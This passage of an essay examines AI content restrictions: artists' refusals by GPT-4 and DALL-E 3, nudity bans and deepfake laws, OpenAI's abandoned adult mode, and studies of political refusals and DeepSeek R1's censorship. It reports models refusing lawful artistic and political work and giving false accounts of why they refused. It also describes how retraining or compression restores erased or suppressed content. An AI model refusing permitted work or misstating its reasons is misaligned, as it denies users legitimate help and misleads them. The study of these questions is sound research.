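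One participant, who makes homoerotic art, asked GPT-4 for help with poetry. It wrote in such old-fashioned romantic language that he compared it to "the most closeted poet I've ever read", and it refused when he asked for something more explicit. He argued that erotic poetry can teach people things that the dominant culture may not tell them. Another participant wanted a female sphinx in the style of the painter Gustave Moreau, but DALL-E 3 wouldn't generate one with bare breasts. A third noticed more refusals when a scene included women.

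DALL-E 3 rejected 401 of the group's 2,092 image prompts, or 19 percent. In a statistical model by Taylor and colleagues, "erotic", "body" and "female" were among the words that best predicted rejection, while "male" predicted acceptance. This supports what the artists reported, but one of them wrote 713 of the prompts, about a third, so the words may partly reflect that person's interests. The artists also repeated many prompts, and DALL-E 3 sometimes accepted a prompt it had earlier rejected.

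The artist who makes homoerotic work entered the single word "intimacy" 24 times. DALL-E 3 refused five times, and none of the pictures it produced showed a same-sex couple. A filter that blocks sexual content can't explain the absence of same-sex couples. Other participants complained that DALL-E 3's images were too symmetrical and polished, and that both models tended to make everything cheerful.

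The artists still found uses for the models. A crochet artist made reference pictures, and a textile artist sketched ideas for clients. Several people used GPT-4 for cover letters, and one used it to fix code. The homoerotic artist gave up on erotica and had the two models produce a pitch for an imaginary queer technology company. He concluded that they were very good at work tasks, but that their standard for "safe for work" left out queer people.

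Thirteen volunteers can't represent queer artists in general, and Taylor and colleagues don't claim that they do. Many were more interested in finding the models' limits than in using the models, which probably exposed more refusals. The study also had no comparison group of other artists, so it can't show how much more often queer artists meet refusals. It does show that the refusals blocked serious work, which a count of rejected prompts can't establish.

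Both studies examined finished products, not concept erasure itself. In these products, a refusal could come from a prompt filter, an image filter or the model's training, and outsiders can rarely tell which. The results are therefore better evidence of the rules developers choose than of the side effects of any one method. Erasure under the same rule could affect different content, because it can also damage related concepts that nobody meant to forbid.

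### The case for a blunt rule

The strongest argument for a ban on nudity is that it protects people who never used the model. A sexual picture of a real person, made without their consent, can humiliate them even if everyone knows it is fake, and once it spreads they may never be able to remove it. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* reports that people used xAI's chatbot Grok to "nudify" pictures of real people, including children. This became a public scandal in January 2026.

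Whether a nude picture of an adult is abusive often depends on consent, which is not visible in the prompt or the picture. A company that runs its own model could at least ask for evidence of consent or refuse to edit photographs of real people. The developer of an open-weight model can't do either when others run it, because the developer never sees their requests, and the model can't distinguish an invented face from a real person's.

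The two mistakes also do unequal harm. A painter who can't get a nude from one model can use another tool, but the person in a faked picture can't undo the harm. If one request for nudity in a thousand targets a real person, a complete ban would prevent 9.99 million harmless pictures and 10,000 abusive ones out of ten million requests. Someone could reasonably accept that trade-off, and a developer who releases a model to the public may have no better option.

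The risk that an image model will combine adult nudity with children is a further reason for caution, whether or not people consider nudity indecent.

The defence is strongest for realistic pictures. It is much weaker for GPT-4's refusal to write an erotic poem about invented people, because the poem has no identifiable victim. Taylor and colleagues argue that developers should focus on harm and consent, let users choose less moderation for themselves, and leave abuses such as non-consensual images to the law. That seems feasible for text and for some hosted image services, but with an open-weight image model, the user's consent to see a nude picture doesn't help the person shown in it.

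A blunt rule also has to be enforceable, and the earlier tests showed that models can often be made to produce erased images again. Someone determined to abuse a particular person may be willing to retrain a model, while an artist may not have the time or skill to do so. But many abusers are probably less determined. Anyone who could type a request could use Grok for this kind of abuse, so removing an easy route could still prevent a lot of harm.

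### Laws based on consent

Laws on these images are narrower than a ban on nudity. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated fakes. Since May 2026, it has also required online platforms to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

The United Kingdom goes further for adults by also punishing people for making a fake. Sharing intimate images without consent was already an offence there, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to create one. The government brought these offences into force in February 2026, shortly after the Grok scandal. In December 2025, it had also announced that it would outlaw nudification tools, which make clothed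 people in photographs appear nude.

A 2024 European Union directive requires member states to criminalise making and then publicly sharing fake sexually explicit material of a person without their consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Member states have until June 2027 to put it into national law.

These offences apply to what people do with particular pictures, and none of them makes it illegal for a general image model to draw a nude. A developer who erases nudity from a model is therefore choosing a much broader rule than they require, partly because a model can't consider evidence about consent as a court can.

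### OpenAI's abandoned adult mode

Developers can also move the line. Fortune (2025) reports that in February 2025 OpenAI relaxed its rules on sexual and violent content, describing this as a move away from "AI paternalism". In announcing the new rules, OpenAI embraced "intellectual freedom" and said that AI should let people explore and create without arbitrary restrictions.

The rules are part of the Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) banned sexual content involving minors in all circumstances. Erotica was forbidden by default, with exceptions for scientific, historical, artistic and similar contexts. The company added that it was exploring a "grown-up mode" while keeping a hard line against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. (It reorganised the document in October 2026, so this wording describes the 2025 rule.)

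Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced that month that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. He told critics that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), and compared the policy to age limits for films. The plan covered only text, and Parameter reports that explicit pictures, audio and video would have stayed banned. That fits the distinction between a poem about invented people and a realistic picture. TechSpot contrasts OpenAI's caution with the "Spicy mode" of xAI's Grok.

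OpenAI first planned to release the adult mode in December 2025, postponed it, and in March 2026 shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which retells a Financial Times report, gives several reasons. Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy emotional attachments to the chatbot. Investors expected little profit compared with the damage to the company's reputation. The system for estimating users' ages was wrong about 10 percent of the time. If its error rate were the same for minors and adults, it would treat about 100,000 of every million teenage users as adults.

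Business considerations affected both the announcement and the retreat. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) says Altman announced the feature amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT, and that the company later shifted its focus to business customers. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the adult mode still had no release date and that the restrictions remained. Investors and advisers had helped make the decision to withhold erotica from adults who wanted it, although Altman had said his company shouldn't act as the moral police.

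### When the line is in the weights

Under its Model Spec, OpenAI could override the rule on erotica with its own instructions to the model, but not the ban on sexual content involving minors. But the models had also been trained to avoid sexual content, and The Next Web reports that engineers found it harder than expected to make them produce explicit material reliably. When the engineers trained the models on data that included sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out.

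An erasure that is weak protection against an attacker, as in the experiments where a little retraining brought erased images back, could still be expensive for its own developer to reverse properly. This is probably because an attacker only needs the forbidden content to appear, while a company selling an adult mode needs it to appear when a customer asks for it, without the illegal material and without affecting anyone else.

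A setting is much easier to vary. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards and monitoring, including tighter limits on explicit sexual content (CNA, *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' amid legal pressure*, 2026). Elgan's *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026) takes this as proof that the company can switch off harmful features whenever it likes. OpenAI may be able to add restrictions at will, but the adult mode showed that restrictions trained into the model can be harder to remove.

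Stability AI had a similar experience with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and had to train the model further to loosen a filter it had applied to the training data. Hao and colleagues note that developers can adjust filters on prompts and pictures faster than they can change the data or the model. If such a filter blocks too many pictures of women, for example, its developer can correct it the same day.

Building the ban into the weights can also make it harder to notice. When DALL-E 3 rejected the sphinx, the artist knew that something had blocked her and could complain. An erased model might draw the sphinx in a robe, and she could reasonably conclude that she had written a poor prompt or that the model was bad at drawing sphinxes. Taylor and colleagues make a similar point about style, arguing that people can contest an explicit refusal more easily than a bias that shows only in what a model tends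 to draw.

A developer who erases nudity from an open-weight model could reduce this problem by publishing exactly what the erasure targeted and how it affected lawful pictures. The developer could start by running Riccio and colleagues' prompts on the model before and after the edit, with no other filters attached, to see whether it can still draw childbirth or a breastfeeding baby.

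## Political speech and the charge of censorship

Someone has to decide what unlearning removes from a model, and the methods work the same way whatever that person chooses. In an article on machine unlearning and what he calls "delete culture", the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023) warned that autocrats could use unlearning as a powerful tool for censorship and propaganda. He expected milder cases, such as a company leaving out information for public relations reasons, to raise harder questions.

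Floridi distinguishes between deleting information and blocking it, as Google does when it hides search results under the EU's right to be forgotten. A block is easy to reverse, can apply in one region only, and can come with an explanation, such as a chatbot's notice that a court decision prevents it from answering. Removal from a model's weights is hard to reverse, applies wherever anyone runs the model, and leaves the model unable to indicate that a fact is missing. Floridi counts permanent removal as a benefit for private information, but the same permanence would help a censor suppress political information.

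### Flyers and limericks about ten governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) tested whether language models treat political criticism differently depending on its target. The Board is the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms. It sent seven kinds of request to ten models from six companies: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether to support a leader. The last two asked for a violent limerick and an argument justifying violence against the authorities.

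Each request named one of four targets, such as the head of state or the government in general, in one of ten jurisdictions. Five of these, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The Board made every request five times, in English and from Australia, and collected 13,524 responses, counting flattering flyers as refusals.

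On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive jurisdictions and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones, but the rates varied widely between models.

| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
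| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| All ten models | 14% | 34% |

A general reluctance to discuss politics can't explain the gap, because the models refused 41 percent of the requests for opinions in each group. They also refused over 90 percent of the violent requests in each. After adjusting for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 27. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only ten jurisdictions.

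Some of the models' explanations for refusing were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and said in one reply that it couldn't criticise any political leader, but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the king, which don't apply in Australia. The Board warns that a model's account of its own refusal is not reliable evidence of why it refused, and the Board can't say whether the gap in refusal rates comes from the training data, later training or deliberate restrictions. Local law can't fully explain the refusals, because Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate although criticism of its government is legal. The models may have learned to treat any subject close to Chinese politics as sensitive.

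The wording of the flyer request may have made the problem look worse. The Board imagines demonstrators in Brisbane who want help protesting against events in China or Saudi Arabia, but its prompt placed the protest in the country concerned and did not state that the user was in Australia. Someone who hands out such a flyer in Riyadh could go to prison, so a refusal might be meant to protect them. The models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation. But protecting the user is a weak reason to refuse a limerick, and dissidents may prefer to decide for themselves which risks to take.

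Concern about harm to the user also appears in the models' opinions. The models were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. Among answers that saw no good reasons to protest, 57 percent of those about restrictive governments mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12 percent of those about permissive governments.

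The study measures refusals rather than erasure, and a model that refuses to mock the king of Thailand presumably still contains information about him. The results are still relevant to erasure because removed material would be even harder to notice than these refusals. For example, an image model that has undergone erasure might draw a sphinx in a robe, and a user might not realize that anything had been removed. The study also shows that a model can have unannounced and perhaps unintended political limits.

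### DeepSeek's R1 and Perplexity's version of it

The origin of the limits is clearer in R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) describes Chinese guidance from February 2024 that lists 31 safety risks developers must prohibit, including subverting state power and spreading false and harmful information. DeepSeek's terms forbid users to generate content that undermines national unity or damages the honour of the state.

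*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025), a study of R1's limits, distinguishes two things that look like censorship. "Global censorship" covers what all the major developers' models refuse, such as instructions for making weapons or sexual material involving children. "Local censorship" reflects one developer's policies. The researchers gathered questions on subjects that China's censors delete from the internet, dropped any that at least one of three American models flagged as harmful, and kept those that R1 would not answer properly. About 10,030 English questions remained.

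Dropping the harmful questions made a difference because many prompts in an earlier collection asked for something harmful that merely had a Chinese setting. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83 percent of that collection's 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects, so the collection was a poor test of political censorship.

R1 openly refused only 2.7 percent of the questions in the new collection. For the other 97.3 percent, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, for example that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. A test that counted only explicit refusals would have missed these stock answers.

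People who downloaded R1 and ran it themselves got the same answers, so the restrictions are in the weights. DeepSeek's own service has a further layer of restrictions. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some politically sensitive prompts sent to the service in Chinese produced only an error message, "Content Exists Risk".

In 2025 Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 retrained to remove its political limits. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored subjects, collected 40,000 prompts in several languages that had triggered censored replies, and gathered factual answers for further training. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes a test on over 1,000 examples and reports that the model was as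 good at mathematics and reasoning as before retraining.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* that a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 answered freely, but a compressed copy of it again gave refusals that followed the party line. Compression can also restore knowledge that unlearning has suppressed, so Perplexity's training may have suppressed the refusals more than it removed them. Perplexity had tested the model on a fixed set of questions. Rager and colleagues argue that auditors should instead search for whatever a model refuses to discuss, because a fixed set covers only the subjects its writers thought of.

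Perplexity says it removed censorship from a model, but under the Chinese guidance it removed a safeguard. Further training can add or remove limits, and the technique works the same way whether the subject is the official view of Tiananmen Square or instructions for a chemical weapon.

Although the technique is neutral, its two uses are not equally good. R1's stock answers keep people from learning what a government has done, while anyone can check R1 1776's answers against the historical record. But Perplexity has not said exactly where those answers came from, so its users also depend on a company's judgement of what is accurate.

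Safety researchers regret that a little retraining restores suppressed knowledge, but in this case it let Perplexity undo political censorship in DeepSeek's R1. If DeepSeek had filtered the events of 1989 out of R1's training data, as O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous biology out of their model's, Perplexity would have had to teach R1 that history from scratch. A method that permanently kept weapons knowledge out of a model would therefore be at least as useful to a censor, and perhaps more so, because a filter can probably find a banned event by its name and date more easily than it can separate dangerous virology from ordinary virology.

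### Who should draw up the list

The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, wants AI companies to adopt international human rights law as a minimum standard. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows a restriction on expression only if it is set out in a clear rule, serves a legitimate aim such as public order, public health or the rights of others, and is necessary and proportionate, meaning it is the least intrusive measure that achieves the aim. The think tank acknowledges that the treaty doesn't bind companies and that it is unclear how it applies to a private exchange with a chatbot.

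Companies did poorly by this standard. Seven of the eight that the think tank reviewed had rules on hate speech and disinformation, but none of the seven clearly stated what legitimate aim those rules served. The think tank also gave each company's model 64 lawful but controversial requests. Some requests were for the arguments behind a position, such as that Taiwan is a sovereign state, and others were for a Facebook post promoting it. xAI's Grok 4 accepted all 64, and Alibaba's Qwen3 accepted 53 percent.

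OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 tied at 80 percent but refused different requests. GPT-5 refused only requests for Facebook posts and always set out the arguments when asked. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 21 percent of the requests for arguments, and all of those refusals were on subjects that are sensitive in China. OpenAI seems to have been wary of advocacy in general and DeepSeek of particular opinions, a difference the total score doesn't reflect.

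A company that runs its own model can usually use a filter or a setting, which is easier to limit and reverse than removal from the weights. Under the third condition, it would have to show why those measures were not enough. Removal would be easiest to justify where milder measures fail, as with weapons knowledge in an open-weight model. The think tank doesn't take the argument this far. Its prompts also left out illegal content and existential risks, so its scores don't measure how well developers set limits on weapons information.

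Developers currently decide for themselves what to prohibit. Klyman compared the acceptable use policies of 30 developers, which tell users what they may not do with a model. As of April 2024, the policies contained 127 different prohibitions in total, with 69 in Anthropic's and six in the one from the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Developers wrote the policies without input from users or outside partners. Klyman argues that they wrote them largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks. Such rules can also affect how a model is trained. OpenAI reduced the amount of inappropriate erotic text in GPT-4's training data because such text violated the company's usage policies.

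Companies disclose little about how they apply these rules. Of 14 developers that took part in a transparency study Klyman cites, ten disclosed some general details of enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave users a reason for enforcement decisions.

One defence of this arrangement is that a private company may decide what its product does, much as a publisher decides what to print. *Generative AI Developers Should Commit to Free Speech and Access to Information* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2024) argues for human rights standards but concedes that the law may protect a company's freedom to moderate content. It would also be strange to force a company to write propaganda for anyone who asked. The variety in Klyman's count and the think tank's scores supports this defence, because a person who dislikes one model's limits can use another.

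The defence weakens if there are few good alternatives or if people can't see the model's limits, since they won't switch models over a gap they haven't noticed. Many people also never chose the model they use, because it is built into another company's product. And a private company may be carrying out a government's wishes, as DeepSeek's terms show.

Others would say that developers don't need anyone's permission to erase knowledge in the clearest cases, above all when it could help someone kill very large numbers of people. The agreement that Naseh and colleagues call global censorship supports this view. Klyman's count is consistent with it, since all 30 policies prohibited illegal content, which would cover most weapons. Only seven named weapons, fewer than the nine that restricted political content such as campaigning, but that difference mainly reflects what developers thought worth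 spelling out. The human rights test also supports this view, because preventing mass killing is plainly a legitimate aim.

That agreement covers knowledge of mass-casualty weapons as a category, but not everything a developer might put in it. Much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, and someone still has to decide which virology papers to remove. The category can also grow. The Chinese list includes "endangering national security", which could apply to political pamphlets as well as pathogens. Developers can therefore claim wide support for removing the category only if they define it narrowly and in writing.

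### Ways to make the choice legitimate

The leading companies have gone furthest in publishing their rules and the reasons for them. The October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec organises its guidance under five values, including harm minimisation and human agency, within firm boundaries that the company sets. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, explains why the model should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Critics can dispute the published reasons and check whether they are applied consistently. If a model writes a flyer against one president but not another, a reader can ask which published principle explains the difference.

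However, it is harder to check a model against broad values than against specific rules, and human rights law requires rules to be clear enough that people can tell what they forbid. A larger problem is that both documents describe how a model should behave but don't list what a company removed from the training data or the weights, so someone could read both in full and not learn that a subject was missing.

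Public input could give the rules a broader basis. Klyman describes a project in which researchers surveyed Americans about how language models should behave, then used the answers to fine-tune an Anthropic model. A survey could reasonably ask whether a public model should know how to make nerve agents, or whether it should mock heads of state. But Americans can't answer for users in Thailand, and a majority may be willing to lose speech that matters mainly to a minority. Klyman doubts that such efforts make up for the fact that no democratic process chose these companies to decide.

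A democratic parliament has the mandate that companies lack, but lawmakers have so far used it cautiously. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies to regulators and to firms that build on the models, but it does not require those policies to ban any particular use. China's rules do specify what to ban, so a law can be the source of the censorship. The Oversight Board's results suggest that such a law may also affect answers far outside the country that passed it. The Board relies on the United Nations' guiding principles for business, which say that a company facing conflicting demands should look for ways to honour internationally recognised rights.

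The United States is considering a different kind of rule. In July 2026, its Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, objects that all but one of the Commission's examples are hypothetical and contrasts them with the refusals the Oversight Board measured. The proposal at least addresses changes that users can't see, but an agency that decides which answers count as distorted would hold some of the power that worried Floridi.

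Letting users choose their own settings avoids the need for everyone to agree. Calvet-Bademunt suggests that companies set a minimum standard for all and let people choose stricter filters. This suits satire and political advocacy, and perhaps nudity in some hosted services, because adults can reasonably want different things. But a setting can only control what the model can still do. Removable modules like those of Roland and colleagues would allow more choice, but the developer would still decide what went into each module and who could switch it on.

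None of these procedures can govern a hidden removal until someone discloses it. The Oversight Board asks companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or a government request has influenced an answer. That works for refusals and filters, but a model that has lost the knowledge can't detect the gap in its own answer. The notice therefore has to appear elsewhere, most naturally in the published rules or the model card. It should list the subjects the developer tried to remove, the method, the reason, any government that asked for the removal, and the lawful abilities that the removal weakened. Companies could publish this voluntarily, but only a law can compel unwilling companies to do so.

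Someone outside the company would then have to check the notice. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* calls for continuous assessment by independent experts. Its method of asking the same question about many countries would help, since it could reveal a country about which a model gives unusually little information. If a developer has edited an open-weight model and the earlier version is also public, testers may be able to compare the two, as Deng and colleagues did to identify erased concepts in image models. If the developer filtered the data before training, there is no earlier version to compare. Auditors would need to see the filter and a sample of what it discarded, but the Future of Free Speech found in 2025 that none of the eight companies it studied had disclosed its training data.

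Disclosing everything removed about weapons would be unwise, because a list of the discarded papers would show people where to find dangerous information. A developer could instead publish the category and the reasons for removal, and show the list to outside experts in confidence. Political subjects don't need this secrecy. Telling the public that a model has lost the history of a protest doesn't help anyone build a weapon, so a developer who removes such material can't justify hiding the removal on safety grounds.
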